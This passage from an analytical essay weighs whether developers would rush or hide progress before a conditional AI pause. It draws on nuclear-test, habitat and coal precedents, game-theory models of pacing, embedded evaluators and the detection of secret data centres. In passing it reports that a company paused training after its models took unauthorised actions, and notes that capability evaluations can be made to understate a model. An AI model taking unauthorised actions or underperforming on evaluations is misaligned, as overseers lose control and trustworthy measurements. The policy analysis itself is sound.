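The dates roughly separate the two causes. Of the year's 77 tests, 22 took place at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Pacific, between 5 May and 26 July. The August announcement can't have caused those, although the laboratories may have expected a halt ever since the Soviet one in March. The 36 Nevada tests, a little under half of the total, came after the announcement. The laboratories had usually alternated between the Pacific and Nevada from year to year, but in 1958 they used both, which makes it more likely that the autumn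 series in Nevada was extra work done because a halt was coming. Even so, the announcement can reasonably account for no more than half of the total, since some of the Nevada devices would have been ready for testing anyway.

The rush was large compared with the number of tests the moratorium prevented. Eisenhower meant the moratorium to last one year, but it lasted until 1961. At the pace of the earlier record years, nearly three years without tests would have avoided roughly as many explosions as the United States set off in 1958 alone. Testing was accelerating, so the number avoided was probably higher. Still, counting only the years without tests, and ignoring the rush before them, would overstate the moratorium's effect.

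The United States conducted 96 tests in 1962, the only year to exceed 1958. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, that peak came between the Soviet Union's surprise return to testing in 1961 and the prospect of a permanent ban on atmospheric tests. Because one limit had just ended suddenly and another was approaching, their effects can't be separated using yearly totals.

### A yield limit with 21 months' notice

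The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came with far more warning. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974 and agreed not to conduct underground tests above 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. Article I, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, applies the limit "beginning March 31, 1976". For almost 21 months, both sides could legally test warheads of any yield underground and keep whatever they learned.

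The terms of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union an opportunity and a clear reason to test their big warheads before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. To judge how far they did so, we would need to compare the number of tests above 150 kilotons they made in those months with the number they made in the same length of time before 1974.

Both sides also had less reason to rush because they had largely stopped wanting the tests the treaty would forbid. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, writes that the need for extremely powerful tests had already fallen sharply by then, because both sides had moved to missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target. The need hadn't vanished for everyone, though. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, American critics complained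 that the treaty would freeze a large Soviet advantage in high-yield warheads, and the payoff table is based on the same fear.

The same critics pointed out that estimates of Soviet yields were uncertain by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test would sometimes look like a 300-kiloton one. Such uncertainty may weaken the incentive to rush, because a country has less to gain from getting its largest tests done early if it thinks it can somewhat exceed the limit later without anyone proving it.

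The treaty went unratified for many years. The White House explained in 1976 that it had waited for a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, because the limit would have been incomplete without it (Ford Library, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*). Each government nevertheless announced that year that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

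### Landowners and the woodpecker

Four governments' decisions are a small sample, and each could be explained another way. Forest owners provide better evidence because thousands of them faced the same law with different amounts to lose.

The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to kill an endangered species or damage its habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine forests in the south-eastern United States, and if one settles on an owner's land, the owner may lose the right to cut the trees or build houses there. Lueck and Michael (2003) explain in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* that an owner can avoid this by never letting the pines grow old enough to attract the bird. The Act is a conditional rule triggered by the bird's arrival, and cutting early lets the owner profit from the land before that can happen.

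Lueck and Michael (2004) tested whether owners cut timber early by comparing land in North Carolina where the woodpecker rules were more or less likely to apply. If the law had no effect, owners should have cut their trees at about the same age in both places. The study found evidence that in the 1980s, the more likely the restrictions were, the younger the trees were when owners cut them. It found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s, though the law and the protected bird were the same.

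Because the comparison is between owners, a general rise in timber prices would not explain the 1980s result. That result is therefore stronger evidence that a rule caused a rush than anything in the naval or nuclear record. The weaker result for the 1990s means that the incentive on paper does not determine how strongly people respond.

Other researchers found the same pattern using different methods. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* reports that owners whose forests lay close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more inclined to cut, and to clear whole stands at once. An earlier study, Michael's *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998), found that timber companies responded to the risk of regulation while other private owners did not. That difference matters for AI because frontier developers look much more like the timber companies.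 They plan ahead, employ lawyers and know what a delay would cost them.

Lueck and Michael found that the Endangered Species Act led to less timber cutting in National Forests in the Pacific Northwest, home of the northern spotted owl, the opposite of its effect on private land. They attributed this to the different incentives on private and public land.

An official announcement can start the rush by itself. In 2006 the US Fish and Wildlife Service told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that its mapmakers were looking for woodpecker habitat to protect. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reported that owners cut down mature pines and applied for permits to clear their lots before the restriction took effect.

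*Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) gives the best figure for the size of such an effect. It estimates that owners developed land on a published habitat map roughly one year earlier than they otherwise would have. The land also lost value when the map came out, so the owners had a real loss to try to avoid. A year is a substantial shift in timing, but some of that land would have been developed soon anyway.

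The Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2007) reviewed four studies of this kind and called them powerful evidence that the Act may be endangering species on private land. Cato is a critic of the Act, and early cutting is only part of the Act's effect, since the law also protects the habitat that remains.

### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

Economists use the term "green paradox" for the worry that a limit on a harmful product makes people use more of it before the limit takes effect. A coal mine owner who expects a law to shrink future sales has reason to sell more coal now, so pollution rises before it falls.

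The Acid Rain Program was a good place to look for such a rush. Congress passed it in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations, and the first limits applied from 1995, so coal owners had about four years to sell their stock. Owners of high-sulphur coal had the most to lose. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) describe their study, *Should we be worried about the green paradox*, as the first empirical test of the idea that announcing limits in advance sets off a rush. They used data on the price, energy and sulphur content of coal delivered to American power stations.

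The only clear support for the theory was a fall in coal prices, which would be expected if owners were trying to sell more. Di Maria and colleagues found some indication that power stations might have burned more coal, and none that the announcement led them to burn dirtier coal. They conclude that the mechanism might have been at work, but that market conditions and other regulations in force at the time prevented a green paradox.

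A mine owner who wants to rush also needs a customer for the extra coal. Power stations burn roughly what electricity demand requires, and cheaper coal doesn't raise that demand much. Alder, by contrast, can rent more chips and train a stronger model without waiting for anyone to buy it.

### What made the difference

| Limit | Notice | What people could keep | Rush beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
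| Capital ships, 1921 | Conference known in advance, terms revealed on the first day | Ships the powers agreed to exempt | Little, apart from Britain's paper orders |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Ten weeks | All test results | Strong |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, 1974 | Almost 21 months | All test results | Likely, size unsettled |
| Woodpecker habitat | No date, only a rising risk | Timber income and land free of restrictions | Clear in the 1980s, faint in the 1990s |
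| High-sulphur coal, 1990 | About four years | Income from any extra sales | Lower prices, no move to dirtier coal |

Notice alone does not produce a rush. The longest warning in the table, for coal, had the least visible effect on what people did, while ten weeks were enough for the weapons laboratories to rush. It seems to matter more whether someone can finish a valuable thing within the notice period. A nearly ready test device takes weeks to finish and a stand of pine can be cut in days, while a battleship takes years to build. AI is more like the test devices, since the leading companies release new models several times a year. Ten weeks would not be enough to plan and train a new model from scratch, but could be enough to finish one already in training.

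For a rush to happen, people also have to be able to keep what they finish. The laboratories kept their test results, the landowners kept their timber money, and Japan kept *Mutsu*. The clearest restraint in the record came after the Washington powers agreed which ships would be kept, when Japan stopped building the others before it had to.

People will also produce more of whatever a limit counts. Part-built ships counted under the Washington rule, and Britain ordered ships it did not mean to pay for. If an AI pause exempted training runs begun before a certain date, a company could start several it had no serious plan to finish and then trade them away in the negotiations.

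### Where AI is different

Finishing *Mutsu* in time gave Japan one battleship, which counted against a fixed tonnage, but the owner of a trained model can run as many copies as it has computers for. A model finished the day before a pause could therefore do far more for Alder than one ship could do for a navy, unless the rule also limited the computing power Alder used to run it.

A sprint is also harder to undo because models can be copied. When Japan began scrapping its ships, the American ambassador in Tokyo could report how many it had dismantled. If a pause required Alder to delete a model it had finished too late, an inspector could watch someone erase the file and still not know whether another copy existed elsewhere.

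Even after an honest deletion, a company's engineers would remember which methods worked in a large training run, which failed and roughly how much better the next model would be if the company spent more. They could use that knowledge on the first day after the pause. The 1958 tests are a closer match here than the ships, because their purpose was to learn something, and no treaty could have erased what the laboratories' scientists learned. The ships are a smaller example of the same thing. Britain gave up the G3s, but it alone among the powers could lay down new ships after the conference that used the latest design ideas.

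In Washington, naming in advance the ships that each side could keep took away nearly all the gain from building another. Naming the models that each company may keep would work less well. It would take away the gain from selling or using an extra model, but a company that sprinted would still come out of the pause knowing more than it otherwise would have. The more of a sprint's value lies in those lessons rather than in the model, the less any rule about models alone can achieve. How the value divides between the two is an open question.

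In one respect, developers should have less reason to rush before an AI pause than navies had before limits on battleships. Hughes's plan would not let a navy lay the keel of a replacement until the old ship was 17 years old, so a battleship built in time to be kept could matter for a generation. A new AI model usually loses its advantage within months, although it would keep that advantage during a pause that also stopped its rivals.

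## Why would a developer hide its progress?

Hiding its progress lets a company keep going after the pause should have begun, whereas sprinting gets it ahead beforehand. To hide, a company may only need to stay silent. Alder, for example, can train a model and use it in-house without mentioning it, or run a capability evaluation and keep the result to itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public are poorly equipped to measure the risks of models that developers use internally, because they see so little of that use.

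Some companies would rather look stronger than they are. Whether a company gains by hiding progress or by exaggerating it depends on whom the trigger stops.

### Hiding and exaggerating under each trigger

Under an own trigger, a company that admits crossing the line has to stop while its rivals keep working. Suppose Alder leads Birch by 3 units when its model crosses, and the pause lasts six months. As in the sprint example, each unit of lead earns a third of a point a month. If Alder reports the result and stops, Birch draws level after three months, reaches the line and has to stop too. Alder earns 1.5 points before its lead disappears. If Alder hides the result and keeps working, its lead stays at 3 units until Birch reaches the line, reports it and stops. The lead then grows to 6 units by the end of the six months, and Alder earns 7.5 points, 6 more than if it had reported the result.

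Under a shared trigger, Alder gives up much less by reporting, because its report stops Birch as well. Alder keeps its 3-unit lead for all six months and earns 6 points. If it hides the result until Birch crosses the line and sets off the pause, it earns the same 6 points. It does better only if it also works secretly through the pause, which earns it 7.5 points, 1.5 more than reporting.

That assumes both companies work at the same pace. If Birch is catching up, Alder should report its result at once to freeze its lead. If Alder is pulling away, perhaps because its new model is helping to build the next one, Alder gains by keeping quiet. Birch would then gain from an early pause, and might even falsely claim to have reached the trigger, because the pause would stop its faster rival as well as itself.

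Under a closeness trigger set at four points, Alder has reason to overstate its best model, and Birch has reason to overstate how close it is. But Birch would be unwise to boast at five points, since Alder could see the trigger coming and speed up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) recounts an earlier finding that firms in a research race are most willing to add effort when they are close together. Birch therefore does best to look far behind until it is within four points, then reveal all its progress at once. Under a policy like Anthropic's, a company need not pause without a significant lead, so Birch instead has reason to look weak, which can keep the leader paused.

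| Trigger | Who gains from hiding | Who gains from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| **Own** | Any developer over the line | Nobody, as far as the pause goes |
| **Shared** | A developer over the line whose position is improving | A developer short of the line whose position is getting worse |
| **Closeness** | A follower still outside the set distance | A follower almost within it, and a leader whose rival is about to reach it |

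For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Some of the more sceptical said the leading companies have an incentive to exaggerate their abilities because they depend on investors. Under an own trigger, such a company would want investors to think its models are strong and regulators to think they are weak.

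If the terms of a pause are still being negotiated, governments may also hide their progress to get better ones. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews earlier models of states that arm before bargaining. In one, states that others see as weak tend to arm in secret to get better terms. In another, states hide their strength for the same reason, even when this makes war more likely.

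### When does hiding pay?

For a company that cares only about its average profit, hiding pays when

$$G \times T > p \times F$$

where G is the monthly gain from carrying on instead of pausing, T the number of months the company expects to go undetected, p the chance that someone eventually catches it, and F the penalty if they do.

Suppose Alder would gain 50 million dollars a month by hiding its progress for six months, and has a 30 per cent chance of getting caught. Its total gain would be 300 million dollars, so the penalty has to exceed 1 billion dollars (300 million divided by 0.3) before Alder would expect to lose money by hiding. If the chance of getting caught is only 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 3 billion, and if Alder can also hide for a year, it has to exceed 6 billion. A fine that Alder couldn't pay would deter it no more than one that took everything it had, though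 a penalty can also include lost customers, staff and contracts.

The monthly gain is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate, because it depends on what a company can do with a model it has to keep secret. A company can still do a lot with such a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise, including AI development itself, gives a company an advantage too valuable to forgo. It quotes Amodei as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed guessed that $100,000 of computing could do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries.

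A hidden model that speeds up research also makes each month of hiding worth more than the last. If Alder's gain started at 50 million dollars a month and doubled every three months, it would gain about 577 million dollars from six months of hiding, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.9 billion dollars to deter it.

A bigger prize for winning can also make firms more secretive. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product, with a fixed reward for the winner. Each firm can use an old method or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or keep it secret. Patenting reveals the discovery to the rival, which can then change its plans and may end up in a stronger position to bargain over the licence.

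In Kim and Poggi's model, firms disclose and license their method when the reward is moderate, and innovation speeds up. They hide it if the reward is very large and the law strongly protects firms that were already using a method when someone else patented it. The reward for leading in AI looks closer to very large than to moderate. But the firms in the model face no danger and no pause, so the result applies to the temptation to hide a breakthrough, not to the whole decision.

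A leader can also benefit from disclosing its progress. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) finds that a leader sometimes publishes partial results, even though they help its rival, because publishing shows its commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to quit. An AI company far enough ahead might reveal a model for the same reason, unless doing so would trigger a pause.

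### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Neither of those theories includes the risk of a disaster that would ruin both competitors, and that risk is the main reason to expect AI companies to hold back voluntarily. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down, and what happens if they can't see each other's latest work.

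Each firm in the model chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of safety research and how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A firm at the threshold can stay there by moving at speed g, or it can go faster and exceed the safe level.

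The frontier poses no danger at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and may become more likely the further the frontier is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever is ahead. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

Until then, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

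$$e^{\alpha A - \beta B}$$

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance equally.

They compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it together. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may keep going for a while, but if safety is not too far behind, it then waits for its rival or safety to catch up.

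Which strategy is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has in the model. In the table, a strategy is stable if neither firm gains by abandoning it alone.

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; firms that are level on the threshold can't keep pacing |
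| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The limits come from comparing the danger with the extra profit. A racing firm advances faster than a pacing firm by 1 − g. If both race, profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and each firm prefers a race to a truce if the danger is smaller than that. A firm whose rival is racing anyway compares the danger with (1 − g)α, the growth it gives up by slowing down alone. If the rival will never hold back, a leader on the threshold gains by holding back for a while only when the danger exceeds (1 − g)α.

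Between the limits, the firms need to trust each other, as in the stag hunt. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5, the discount rate at 3 and the effective hazard at 0.9. The limits are then 0.5 and 1. As a multiple of a firm's starting rate of profit, pacing together from the threshold is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing together about 0.345, so both prefer pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it races from the start, so a leader that expects its rival to race will race too.

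Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all widen the range in which pacing is stable. All of this assumes that each firm sees what the other is doing.

### A lead that the rival can't see

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time, L, before deploying it, and that its rival learns how capable the model is only at deployment. Both firms begin by pacing, and each continues as long as the other appears to have paced, but otherwise races. Each firm keeps pacing because it fears starting a race.

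A longer lag weakens that threat because it gives a cheat more time before the rival can respond. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains 1 − g on its rival in each unit of time, so it leads by L(1 − g) when the rival finds out. If safety advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, that lead is three months of full-speed work. The rival then races too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the gap never closes and the cheat earns higher profits until disaster strikes.

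When the effective hazard is below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag, because a race is so dangerous that even a cheat with a large lead would be worse off starting one. Between the limits, there is a longest lag at which pacing holds, where cheating and pacing are worth the same. This longest lag exists provided the hazard never rises above the upper limit, however far the frontier gets ahead of safety.

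The table below uses Fudenberg and Koh's formula with the same α, β, g and discount rate as the example above, assuming the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold. The last column shows how much more a cheat would earn at each lag than if its rival had kept up.

| Rate of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds | Extra profit from the secret lead |
|---|---|---|
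| 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

The lags are in the model's own units of time and don't translate into months, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers. When the danger is only slightly above the lower limit, a secret lead worth a few per cent of profit is enough to end the truce. The truce can survive a long period in which neither firm knows what the other has built if the danger is close to the upper limit.

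The model probably understates the temptation to hide. It assumes that an undeployed AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody, whereas a real company can use one to help develop the next. It also gives both firms the same lag, which neither can lengthen. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example through outside evaluators working inside the company, because cheating would then draw a response sooner.

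Secrecy also hurts a company that wants to stop, because it can't easily show that it has stopped. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but called it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from those remarks. In this earlier model, a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Meanwhile the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped loses market share and both firms still face the danger.

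If information is delayed long enough on average, neither firm ever has a good time to stop first. Both may then race until a disaster occurs, even where prompt information would have led them to stop. Faster information shortens the race, but each firm would still prefer that the other stop first.

Trust matters as well. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would both be better off stopping immediately if both were willing to, but each may face a rival that never stops. If each firm thinks such a rival is likely enough, every outcome is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. In that middle range, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to see. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when news travels even faster.

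### Would danger or lost sales deter the hider?

A company that hides a dangerous model is exposed to the danger too, which is a serious objection to the idea that developers will hide whenever they can. This is why pacing survives any lag in the most dangerous region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the strength of the deterrent depends on how large the company thinks the risk is. A company whose model has crossed a line sees the test result before anyone else does. If the result frightens its leaders, they may stop without being told to. If they think the test gave a false alarm, or that someone drew the line too low, they can hide the result with a clear conscience.

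The firms in that model also count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms counted the public's losses as well. A company could therefore hide its progress despite a danger that the public would find intolerable.

Openness doesn't always calm a race either. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states compete to build a dangerous technology, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. If they know each other's capabilities, they may compete less because they are far apart, or cut safety drastically to win because they are close. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except when a small lead nearly decides the race. This could be true of AI if the first company to automate its own research can't be caught. But not knowing a rival's progress can also speed up a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute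 part of the American hurry to build an atomic bomb to uncertainty about German progress, and quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

The other main objection is that AI companies depend on selling their models, and a hidden model brings in no sales. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected them to release such models. Pressure from investors and the need for revenue came up in ten interviews as reasons to release. A start-up founder said that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and that holding a model back is expensive. As reasons to keep models in-house, the risk of helping competitors came up in 12 interviews, and the shortage of computing power, which a company can use either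 to serve customers or to do research, came up in 10. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the proportions are a rough guide at best.

A company can also avoid much of the loss from hiding its best model by selling a weaker one. One PhD student in the study expected companies to keep their strongest model private and use it to train cheaper ones for customers, a technique called distillation. The company would then have sales to show investors, while rivals and the public saw only the weaker model.

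Under an own trigger, lost sales do little to deter a company that has already crossed the line from hiding its model, because it couldn't sell the model during an honest pause either. Lost sales matter more to a follower under a closeness trigger, which is free to sell its best model and gives up income by hiding it. A company over the line could try to hide the test result and sell the model anyway, but its customers could then run the test themselves.

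## How long could hidden progress stay hidden?

Whether hiding is worthwhile depends partly on how many months a company can expect to go undetected. In 2026, outsiders learned of some new Anthropic models two to four months late, even though the company was breaking no rule. A company that wanted to hide its progress could probably do so for longer. A whole data centre is much harder to hide, and how long it could stay hidden depends mostly on its size.

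### Models inside a known company

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and called it too dangerous for the public. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay on a blog critical of Anthropic. If they are right, Anthropic had the model for about two months before the public heard of it.

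METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how capable AI systems are, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three unreleased models by codename. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The public learned of Model 2 three to four months after Anthropic had finished training it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report, but it's unclear from the codenames whether either was one of the three.

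Anthropic's staff were already working with these models. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence of a speed-up because employees put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. The answers are better evidence that staff routinely used a model that customers couldn't buy.

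Unreleased models also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times. METR then included newer, unreleased models and got 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who concluded that the acceleration is visible only if you count the internal models. These two figures don't support so strong a claim, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval.

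Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Four hidden months would then contain about eight months of progress at the old speed, or five to twelve across METR's range. American companies are usually only a few months apart, and Amodei says they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. An ordinary delay in disclosure is therefore about as long as an ordinary lead, and such a delay can be enough to end a truce in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

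The number of people who know limits how long a company can keep a secret. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If hundreds of them use a model every day, it probably won't stay secret for years. A test result is easier to keep quiet because only a few people need to see it, and many proposed triggers depend on test results. A company can also make a capability evaluation understate what a model can do, so even a published score can hide progress.

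### A postponed training run

Outsiders find it as hard to confirm that a company has stopped as to discover that it has carried on. Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pause at the start of September, when the company itself revealed it.

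Another delay, of at least six weeks, followed in the autumn, and Amodei announced it in November. On 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to investors. According to Tech Trenches, it disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model, the first and largest stage of training, "for more than a month". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) says the delay was to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

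Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of training from November to January to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

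Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins, so Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. A delay might not show up as a drop in electricity use either, because the computers reserved for the postponed run can do other work in the meantime.

There are still good reasons to believe Anthropic. Even Tech Trenches thinks the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is using the six weeks to set up computers that protect the weights better. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

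A delay is more convincing if it costs the company something, but the cost of this one is unclear. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day the essay appeared. Investors may have liked the announcement or thought a six-week delay unimportant, but the index provider MSCI was also adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

Amodei made a second promise that outsiders can't check. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, and Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could decide which projects count as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that the essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or to publish a log of what the new model was used for.

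An outsider could confirm a delay like this one only by seeing the original plan and the computer records from after it changed. A conditional pause would need the same check.

### Evaluators on the inside

The main proposal for giving outsiders that view is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this alone in September, and OpenAI followed. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that evaluators were the only part of pacing the frontier that Anthropic would take on by itself. The 14-day rule has since gone a little further.

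Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says the companies are letting evaluators in without the full employee-like access they promised. He thinks this is because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. He isn't one of the evaluators, so this is an outside judgement too.

METR's review is the most detailed public example of what inside access can achieve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the review began well before the embedded evaluators' work and is separate from it. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says METR received test scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing, interviewed researchers and was free to reach its own conclusions. Infobae reports that METR also received data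 on training and computing power. This access was enough for METR to establish that the unreleased models existed, when Anthropic had finished training them and roughly how good they were.

But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and according to Infobae, METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the danger METR is worried about.

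His argument is fair for a report on why AI research is accelerating, but much weaker for a trigger, because an evaluator can report that a model passed a test on 3 May, or that a training run began on 10 January, without revealing how anyone built the model. Rivals would still have to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator would still need the right to inspect without asking first. METR, which Anthropic invited in for 11 weeks, could not have seen a training run that started the week after it left.

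Access doesn't guarantee understanding, either. METR found no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it said it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the review. If a trigger required an evaluator to judge how close a company was to some future ability, the evaluator might have to guess, whereas it would be much easier to judge whether a particular run had started.

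### Secret data centres

A large American company would struggle to hide its computers. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, so its suppliers know how much it uses, even if they don't know what for. Secret computing sites matter more in a pact between countries, because a government could shelter one.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, ask in *How to Catch a GPU* how small such a site could be before inspectors could no longer find it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. They estimate that outsiders can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, detection quickly gets worse.

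The estimate is based mainly on heat. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat that the site must remove. Removing it takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual in a satellite image. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of many ordinary buildings, and at 100 nothing distinctive is visible from outside.

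Koopmanschap and Barten also draw on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten say their threshold rests on this single piece of open research. The results show that detection is possible above 10 megawatts, but not that it is impossible below. Intelligence agencies may do better than the published work.

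Electricity records are of limited use for finding a hidden data centre. A utility would notice a customer drawing 10 megawatts day and night, but an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than that, and so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concludes that inspectors should track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings.

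Tracking looks feasible for new chips because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Existing chips are harder to track. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, and a site of 10,000 chips would need only 1 per cent of those.

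Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call this range very uncertain.

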